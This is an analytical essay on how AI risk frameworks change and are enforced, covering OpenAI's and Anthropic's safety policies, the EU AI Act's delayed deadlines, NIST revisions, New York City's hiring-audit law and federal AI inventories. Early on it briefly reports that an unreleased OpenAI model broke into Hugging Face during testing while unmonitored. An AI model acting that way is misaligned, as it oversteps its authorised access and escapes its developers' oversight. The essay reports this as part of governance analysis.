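OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion are fairly convincing for the chatbots of 2025, which could write propaganda but not control whole populations. They are less convincing for the critical level, since a model that persuasive could easily cause harm on the scale OpenAI requires. Instead of dropping persuasion, OpenAI could have made it a "research category". The same revision created these categories for dangers that did not yet meet all the conditions, and moved nuclear and radiological risks there.

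OpenAI published its reasons and, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, thanked outside researchers and other companies for their help. But it chose whom to ask and made the final decision, so a critic like Mowshowitz could only object afterwards.

### A model that arrived before the update

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development of any model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that these safeguards were still missing. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before it had such a model.

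On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have critical cyber capabilities. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities.

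In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its automatic monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needed. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the critical level.

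OpenAI thus changed its practice within weeks, much faster than a legislature could have changed a law. On 18 August the company said it would also "evolve" its framework, but it seems not to have published a third version by early December. It has instead described its newer safeguards in separate posts, most recently *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. The 2025 framework never defined the safeguards that would allow work to resume, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company obeyed its own instruction to halt.

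### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more often. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December.

| Version | Effective date | One of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
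| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring one level of security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI that automates AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Gave an independent trust the power to approve outside reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
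| 3.4 | July 2026 | Let the company show fully unredacted risk reports to fewer employees |

Some of these changes came from experience. Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and explained that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. That is sensible, but a company can give the same reason for relaxing any deadline it misses. Not every change loosened the policy, however. Version 3.2, for example, made it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer.

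Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the policy's central promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards.

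Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that one developer cannot make the world safe by pausing on its own, because careless rivals that continued would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The argument depends on what a pause would achieve. If rivals would soon release equally dangerous models anyway, a pause by Anthropic might prevent little harm. But a firm promise could persuade a rival to make one too, or give legislators a standard to copy, and Anthropic gives up some of that influence by making its promise conditional. The company also acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it dropped the stricter promise before anyone could see whether it would work.

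In return, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and sets public goals for its safety work, which it says are not hard commitments. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. This leaves more to the company's judgement. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic has a relatively strong safety culture but still considers it inadequate.

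Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes, and its August 2026 risk report explains the latest ones. Readers can follow the changes, but the policy does not give them a chance to comment beforehand.

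### When a rival moves first

Both companies have written rules for competing with less careful rivals. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

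For example, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of expert attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It might argue that keeping the stricter safeguards would only lead attackers to use the rival's model. But some attackers may already know OpenAI's products or have no access to the rival's, so weaker safeguards could still lead to more attacks. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later strengthens its own.

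Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company will do in different competitive situations. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
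| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it is safe | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has such a model but weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

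The last row, probably the situation people worry about most, does not appear in Anthropic's policy but follows from the other rows. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises do not cover. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

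OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a forecast about a competitor's next model could end that promise. Forecasts are sometimes right, and waiting for proof could leave a careful developer with little influence. But a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to believe that its rivals are close behind.

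### How the EU moved its deadline

The EU amended its AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* dates the proposal to November 2025. Legislators failed to reach a deal on 29 April 2026 but agreed on one on 7 May. Governments gave their final approval on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

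Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the aims as simplifying the law, reducing the burden on companies and addressing acknowledged implementation problems. One was that providers still had no harmonised standard for managing risk.

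The delay gives Perlach 16 more months to prepare, and leaves job applicants without the Act's protection for the same period. It also benefited companies that had waited. If Perlach had hired consultants in 2025 to meet the August deadline, it would have paid for work that its rival Aumeister could put off. But waiting as Aumeister did would have been risky, because the deal might have failed again.

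The Omnibus added duties too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office among the eight main changes. One prohibition covers AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and the European Commission announced in December 2026 that this ban had taken effect. The National Law Review therefore warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause.

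Legislators had to agree on these changes, and outsiders could follow the proposal for eight months and try to influence it. But a rejected job applicant would have found it much harder to get legislators' attention than a head of government would. AI Law Wiki reports that the exemption for machinery followed lobbying by the German chancellor.

### Why NIST's revision is slower

Companies use NIST's framework voluntarily, but they do not control its text. NIST consulted on the 2023 version through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. But the White House, in a part of its July 2025 AI Action Plan about free speech, instructed NIST to delete topics such as misinformation and climate change from the framework.

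In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still read "a revised version is in progress". Several vendors report a version 2.0 on their websites, but NIST's page did not show one. A company that receives a "version 2.0" checklist from a consultant should therefore ask which NIST document it comes from.

NIST is also trying to speed up standards writing. Under its Zero Drafts pilot, it collects comments, prepares a thorough draft and submits it to a standards body, which then has less to write from scratch. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the first draft, a set of templates for public documents about AI, was open for comment until 16 September.

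International standards usually change more slowly. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, when its member bodies vote to keep, revise or withdraw it. A revision then goes through several drafts and rounds of comments, which can take years. ISO published the first edition of ISO 31000 in 2009 and the second in 2018, and is still drafting the third. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, so its first regular review could come as late as 2028.

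| Text | Who decides on changes | Recent pace | Are reasons published? | Can outsiders comment first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Second version after 16 months | Yes | Those OpenAI consults |
| Anthropic's policy | Its board, after consulting the Trust | Nine versions in under three years | Yes | No general right to |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and national governments | About eight months from proposal to law | Yes | Yes, during the legislative process |
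| NIST's framework | NIST, partly on White House instructions | Unfinished 13 months after the instruction | Briefly, in the AI Action Plan | They could for the 2023 version |
| ISO 31000 | National standards bodies | Nine years between editions | Briefly, in a list of changes | Yes, through national bodies |

A developer's own policy therefore adapts faster than law, but not every voluntary text does. The EU amended a binding law in less time than NIST has spent revising voluntary guidance. Companies can still add harms to their own lists while they wait for such revisions.

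### How crosswalks work

A company working in several countries may have to follow three or four frameworks at once, and crosswalks can help it reuse its work across them. To make a crosswalk, an analyst identifies what a provision in one framework requires, then lists the provisions in other frameworks that have similar requirements.

The OECD's 18-row table for the step of identifying harm refers readers to Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act, clauses 6 and 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, parts of NIST's Govern and Map functions, and texts from Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore. If Perlach had already described its ranking software and tested it for bias under NIST's framework, it could use the table to find where the same evidence would help under the AI Act.

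The OECD warns that the table is "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may differ. Perlach's bias tests could support its EU assessment, but they would not show whether the remaining risk was acceptable under Article 9. The OECD's process also covers the people who labelled the training CVs, and the tests would provide no information about them.

A match may also work in only one direction. A full OECD assessment of harm to applicants and labellers would contain much of what Perlach needed for a narrower assessment of applicants alone, but the narrower one would leave out the labellers. Chains of matches are even less reliable. If one framework covers applicants and energy use, a second covers energy use and labellers, and a third covers only labellers, each overlaps with the next, but the first and third have nothing in common.

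Crosswalks can save repeated work without hiding the gaps if they include a column for what remains to be done. Perlach could write "decide whether the residual risk is acceptable" beside the match between its NIST tests and the AI Act, and "ask the contractor about working conditions" beside the match with the OECD guidance.

Companies must also keep crosswalks up to date. A crosswalk made in 2025 would still point to the right article of the AI Act, but a calendar based on it would have the wrong deadline. FPF (2026), a think tank on data policy, notes that the Commission has not yet issued guidelines on parts of the Act that cover risk and quality management. These parts let some companies combine the Act's procedures with those they already follow under other EU laws, so the guidelines could change how much work a company can reuse.

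### A procedure for combining frameworks

A company could combine its obligations and its own priorities in five steps:

1. **List the laws for each system.** Record where people use the system, what role the company has there, which duties apply and when they start.
2. **Meet every legal minimum.** If two rules set different limits for the same thing, follow the stricter one wherever both apply.
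3. **Add the company's other risks.** Look for harms that none of these laws covers, using voluntary frameworks and the views of affected people.
4. **Record conflicts.** Note where one design or process cannot satisfy every rule, who decided what to do about it, and why.
5. **Set triggers for review.** Choose dates and events that will reopen the assessment, and name someone to watch for each.

A company should not skip the second step by assuming that one country's law is stricter than all the others. An error limit of 0.3% is stricter than one of 0.5%, but an annual audit can't be ranked against an error limit, and a company may need both.

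It also helps to keep legal duties separate from voluntary promises, as frontier developers have begun to do. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy or differ from it. For example, its policy does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk. Separate documents are easier to match to each law, but they let a company weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that a regulator enforces, so readers have to compare both.

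### Perlach in Germany, Texas and New York City

Perlach sells the same ranking software in all three places, but its role and the main AI rules differ:

| | Germany | Texas | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI rule for the software | The AI Act's high-risk duties, from December 2027 | A ban on intentional unlawful discrimination, since January 2026 | A yearly independent bias audit, enforced since July 2023 |
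| Who has the duty | Perlach and the employer | Perlach and the employer | The employer |
| Limit on unequal results | No fixed number, but the residual risk must be acceptable | None, and unequal results alone do not prove intent | None, but the employer must publish them |

Older laws also apply. German employers must already follow anti-discrimination and data protection law, and US federal law forbids discrimination in hiring in Texas and New York City. The managers therefore should not treat the European delay, or Texas's focus on intent, as permission to ignore unequal results.

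#### What the New York audit measures

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces their judgement. Their auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio.

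If 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs through Perlach's software, and 110 of the men and 40 of the women score above the median, the rates are 55% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio for women is then 40 ÷ 55, or about 0.73. The employer has to publish this ratio, but the city's law sets no minimum.

Perlach has no duty under this law, though its customers need data for the audit and may buy elsewhere if the company cannot provide it. Perlach could also learn from the result, since a ratio of 0.73 might partly come from the way the software treats career breaks, which would matter in Germany and Texas too. But the audit does not cover disability, so even a perfect ratio would leave the risk to disabled applicants unexamined.

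Perlach would therefore add disability and career breaks to its own tests everywhere. It would also add the labellers to its scope, because none of the three AI rules covers them. It would assess the support chatbot with a short questionnaire. These additions take less work than they seem to, since the engineers can run most of the tests on one version of the software.

#### Conflicts between the places

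If Perlach wanted to repeat the New York audit with German applicants, it would need data on their ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. Orrick reports that the Omnibus extended the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection, so the managers would have to check whether their test qualified. If it did not, they could use invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

Correcting a bias can also create a legal conflict. Perlach could raise every woman's score by a few points to make up for career breaks. EU law allows limited measures to help a disadvantaged group, but US federal law forbids adjusting scores on employment tests by sex or race, so the same change could be illegal in Texas and New York. Removing employment gaps from the ranking would avoid this conflict, because the software would apply the same rule to all applicants.

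If no single solution is lawful everywhere, Perlach can make separate versions for different markets. The engineers would then have to test each version and might forget to correct an error in one of them, so the managers should do this only when laws really conflict. If they kept weaker safeguards in Texas simply because the law there allowed them, they would expose Texan applicants to an error they already knew how to reduce.

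#### What should reopen the assessment

Perlach could turn the OECD's advice to review scoping after significant changes, including changes in the law, into more specific triggers:

- **Dates:** the yearly New York audit, and June 2027, six months before the AI Act's duties begin.
- **Published texts:** a new version of NIST's framework, or the reference for the European risk management standard.
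- **Suppliers:** a change in the safety framework of the company that supplies the support model. If that company stops tracking a risk, Perlach has to find out whether anyone still tests for it.
- **Products:** a new connection between the chatbot and the ranking software.
- **Results:** an error rate above the limit for any group of applicants.

Each trigger needs an owner. A lawyer might notice a new deadline but would not see that the engineers had connected two products.

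The managers should also make it easier to add a harm to the register than to remove one. Any employee could add a harm immediately, but removing one would require a written reason and approval from someone outside the product team. An unnecessary entry might take the engineers a few hours to test, whereas a mistaken deletion could lead to applicants losing interviews before anyone noticed. Because the register would grow, the managers would also need to review old entries once a year. They should not delete a harm only because NIST's new version no longer mentions it.

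## How organisations behave under each kind of framework

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, combines the two kinds of framework. The city set what a bias audit must measure, but each employer judges whether the law covers the way it uses its software, and therefore whether it needs an audit. The law is old enough for researchers to have studied how employers used that freedom.

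### Compliance with New York's hiring law

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's AI hiring law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. Software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

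Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives Perlach's ranking 40% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 30% and a short phone call 30%. The law covers the ranking because it has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the ranking, 34% for the CV and 33% for the call, and never uses the ranking to overrule anyone, the law no longer covers it. The same software would still rank the same applicants, most of whom would probably notice no difference.

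An employer that decides it is covered must post a summary of its latest audit and notify applicants that it uses such a tool. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

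| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit and 3% a notice. Only 11 had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers understood it.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so these percentages are not compliance rates. The 18 audits would mean that 90% of covered employers had complied with the duty to publish if the law covered 20 of them, but only 9% if it covered 200.

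An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or paid for one and kept it private. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows and which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs.

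The employers' replies suggest that many relied on the limits of the law's scope. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Nobody checked whether the people who replaced those tools were any fairer.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first months, when some employers might still have been preparing to comply.

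### What the posted audits leave out

US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8.

The tools may have been fair, but employers with good results also had more reason to publish. Staff at audit firms interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Another employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the students began their search, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

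The penalties help explain such decisions. A violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost an employer much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. A cautious lawyer could therefore conclude that breaking the city's law is less of a financial risk than complying with it.

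In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer and more widely. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports published by software vendors and auditors. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software. Such software often just stores applications, however, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how many companies broke the law.

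They also found that many applicants' sex or race was missing from the data, which can hide a low impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 135 of 300 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. An auditor who left out those 200 would find rates of 50% and 45%, which give an impact ratio for women of 0.9, and would report no problem. If 100 of the 200 were men, of whom the tool selected 60, and 100 were women, of whom it selected 20, the full rates would be about 52% and 39%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

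Some audits also used test data instead of data from the employer's real applicants, and others combined results in ways readers could not follow. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate bias. This criticism is harsher than a finding of low compliance, because it applies even to employers that complied.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

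When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Two complaints in two years are therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the quality of audits and the independence of auditors. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or of the city's technology office, which could have advised it.

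Those 32 companies came from the Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered only companies that had at least tried to comply in public, and they can't show what was happening at the far larger number of employers that had posted nothing.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them.

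It is unclear how much the law itself was to blame. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department seldom tried it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could fix much of the problem without changing the law. But a more active department would still have to find out how employers weigh their software's output, which it could not learn from their websites.

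#### Changes since the Comptroller's review

The department has changed more than the law has. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division. The paper advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

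However, its early priorities have mostly been other issues, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes new consumer rules on both but no change to the rules on hiring tools. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

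Stronger enforcement may already be changing what employers do. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2023 search and, ideally, ask employers that post nothing why they think the law doesn't apply to them.

### High-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies also apply a shared definition to their own systems. In April 2025 OMB, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which created a single category of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular system put to a listed use does not meet the definition.

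To apply the words "principal basis", agencies must judge how much their officials rely on the software, much as New York's employers must. Two agencies might use the same software to summarise applications for disability benefits. At one, officials rarely open the full file, so the agency classifies the software as high-impact. The other tells its officials to read the file and classifies it as ordinary. The second agency may be right, but only if its officials actually read the files.

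Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can at least see what they decided. The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Some of that growth could reflect better reporting rather than more AI.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 of the 3,611 uses as high-impact, about one in eight. Agencies must test these systems, assess their effects on people's rights, arrange an independent review, monitor them and offer a way to appeal. AI Analytics found an appeal process in only 16 entries, and reports that for any given safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information.

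These gaps do not prove that the safeguards were missing. AI Analytics treats an empty field as "not stated" because the inventories are self-reported and unaudited. The memo also gave agencies until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so many may still have been working on them when they filled in the 2025 inventory. The next inventories will be a better test, because the deadline will no longer explain empty fields.

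GovExec counts 56 agencies that submitted inventories, while AI Analytics counts 41 that reported systems, perhaps because some agencies had nothing to list. Agencies can also use different methods, which the totals don't show. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found that agencies' compliance plans varied widely in how they approached high-impact uses. An agency with a low count may therefore use little risky AI, or it may interpret "principal basis" narrowly.

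#### Waivers

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard for a particular system, for example if applying it would seriously obstruct critical work. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report on the waivers they grant.

A waiver is a more open way for an agency to avoid a duty than classifying a system as ordinary. To use a waiver, the agency has to admit that the system is high-impact, and somebody takes responsibility for the exception. If the agency classifies the system as ordinary, the duties never apply and there is no exception to report. A small number of waivers would therefore be reassuring only if outsiders could also check the systems that agencies did not classify as high-impact.

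### What companies say about their own practice

Surveys can reach many more organisations than a search of websites, but they mostly measure what respondents believe or want to report. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of AI, includes a survey that asks companies which laws and standards influence their decisions about responsible AI. Respondents have named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation more often than any law or standard written specifically for AI.

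This is plausible, since that regulation is older than the AI rules and carries large fines. But a manager who names it may mean that the company redesigned a product, that lawyers added a paragraph to a privacy notice, or only that staff have heard of it. The answer also doesn't show what the company would have done without the regulation. The effect of voluntary frameworks is hard to isolate too, because a company that adopts NIST's framework may already have been more careful than its competitors.

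The New York employer that said it had stopped using automated tools for local jobs gave a more useful answer, because it described a specific change and the reason for it. A researcher with access to its hiring records could check whether the change happened.

Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process contain more detail than survey answers. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD later created a questionnaire for organisations to report how they apply it. In *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), the OECD analysed the answers of 20 organisations. Many described adversarial testing, in which people or other AI systems try to make a model misbehave. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society. Watermarks and other technical ways of showing where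 content came from were still uncommon outside some large companies.

These 20 organisations volunteered and described their own practices. Their reports are good evidence of which practices exist and what developers are willing to say publicly. A smaller company could learn from them. They are much weaker evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour, because a developer could have introduced its testing programme before 2023. Scores for developers' written safety frameworks have the same limitation.

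### When banks assessed the same loans

Banking regulators have tested how far organisations' own methods diverge when they assess the same risk, which AI researchers have not done. A bank has to hold enough capital to absorb losses. Regulators compare that capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Large banks can often use their own models to estimate the risk, with a regulator's approval.

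This gives a bank a reason to estimate its risks optimistically. Suppose it has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio is 10%. With the same loans and capital, a more optimistic model that reduced the weighted total to €83 billion would raise the ratio to about 12%, while a more cautious one that increased the total to €125 billion would lower the ratio to 8%.

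In *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, asked 32 large banking groups to assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. The differences between their estimates could raise or lower a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points, though for 22 of the 32 banks the change was within one percentage point.

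The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed more about how risky each one was. This was especially true for borrowers such as governments, which rarely default and so provide little data for the models. The Committee also examined the banks' real assets and concluded that up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from differences in what the banks owned. The shared portfolio helped separate the effect of these differences from the effect of the banks' models.

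In 2017 the Committee agreed a limit on how much a bank can gain from using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. If the standard method gave €100 billion and the bank's models gave €60 billion, the bank would have to use €72.5 billion. With €7 billion of capital, its capital ratio would be 9.7% instead of 11.7%. The EU began phasing in this rule, known as the output floor, in January 2025.

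#### What carries over to AI

A shared test could work for some AI risks. Regulators could give Perlach, Aumeister and 30 other providers the same descriptions and test results for hiring systems, and ask each provider to estimate the risk and decide whether it was acceptable. If the providers ranked the systems in the same order but set very different limits on acceptable risk, regulators would know that those limits needed more attention than the methods for estimating risk.

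The results for low-default borrowers also give reason for caution about estimates of rare harms. Banks have decades of loan records, yet their models still diverged most where losses were scarce. Frontier developers have no record of AI-assisted pandemics, so their estimates of that risk could easily diverge more.

The output floor is much harder to copy. It depends on a common unit, money, and on a standard method that every bank can apply. AI regulators have no standard calculation that covers a wrongful rejection, a leaked CV and a loss of control, so they have no figure to which they could apply a 72.5% floor. They could set a floor for a narrower quantity, such as error rates in hiring software on an agreed test. Even then, a floor penalises some careful organisations for others' optimism, since a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than its risks justify.

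The banks also had less freedom than most AI developers. Regulators told them what to estimate, approved their models and supervised the results, yet their capital ratios could still differ noticeably. A company that sets its own AI framework also chooses which harms to consider and how to measure them, so its results can differ from a competitor's in more ways.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares similar organisations under a self-set framework and an anchored one. The New York study had no comparison group of employers outside the city, the federal inventories cover agencies that all follow the same memo, and the Hiroshima reports come only from organisations that volunteered. The bank study measured how much estimates varied under only one set of rules.

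Such a comparison would be difficult because organisations choose their voluntary frameworks. If companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 had fewer incidents, the standard might have helped them, or careful companies might have been more likely to seek certification. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying employers with offices in both New York City and New Jersey and comparing how their hiring changed in each place after July 2023. They would need the employers' records, which few would share voluntarily, and would have to exclude jobs that people in either place could do remotely.

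New York's law let organisations decide what it covered, and it produced few public audits. Without a study of this kind, we can't tell how many audits a stricter law would have produced, or whether either law would have reduced discrimination.

### What the frameworks cost

Some costs of meeting a legal duty are roughly the same for small and large companies. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the kind the draft AI Act required, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up figure would be 6.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in €5 million and 0.007% for one that takes in €5 billion.

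These are forecasts from before the law was final, and a company that already has such a system would pay much less. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there are no full accounts of what providers actually spent. Voluntary frameworks cost money too, but a small company can choose a cheaper version or wait, which it cannot do with a legal duty.

Business groups often point to the burden on small firms. Tomkowitz (2026), representing the US Chamber of Commerce, told New York's city council in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* that most small businesses in the state worry about having to follow AI and privacy laws that differ from state to state. He also warned that the council's proposed definitions could cover ordinary software, and objected that some bills would make companies follow standards not yet written.

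That last objection is strong because a company cannot budget for a rule it has not seen, and the EU postponed its own duties partly because its standards were late. The claim about small businesses is weaker because it measures worry rather than spending and comes from an organisation that represents businesses. A more convincing study would record the hours similar small firms spent on the same duty and what they changed as a result.

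Rules can also lead organisations to concentrate on the harms they name. The audit New York requires, for example, leaves out age as well as disability, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying contributed to these omissions. An employer that has money for only one test a year will probably buy the one the city requires, even if older applicants are faring worse. But the evidence from New York gives little reason to think that employers would do more testing if the city reduced its requirements.

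When duties depend on a category, organisations save money by staying out of it. Some will put effort into this that they could have put into reducing harm, and that loss is harder to see in a company's accounts. An employer in New York can change how much weight it gives its software, a federal agency can read "principal basis" narrowly, and an EU provider can describe its product as preparatory. Each may truthfully say it is outside the category, and all 23 employers that said the law did not apply to them may have been right.

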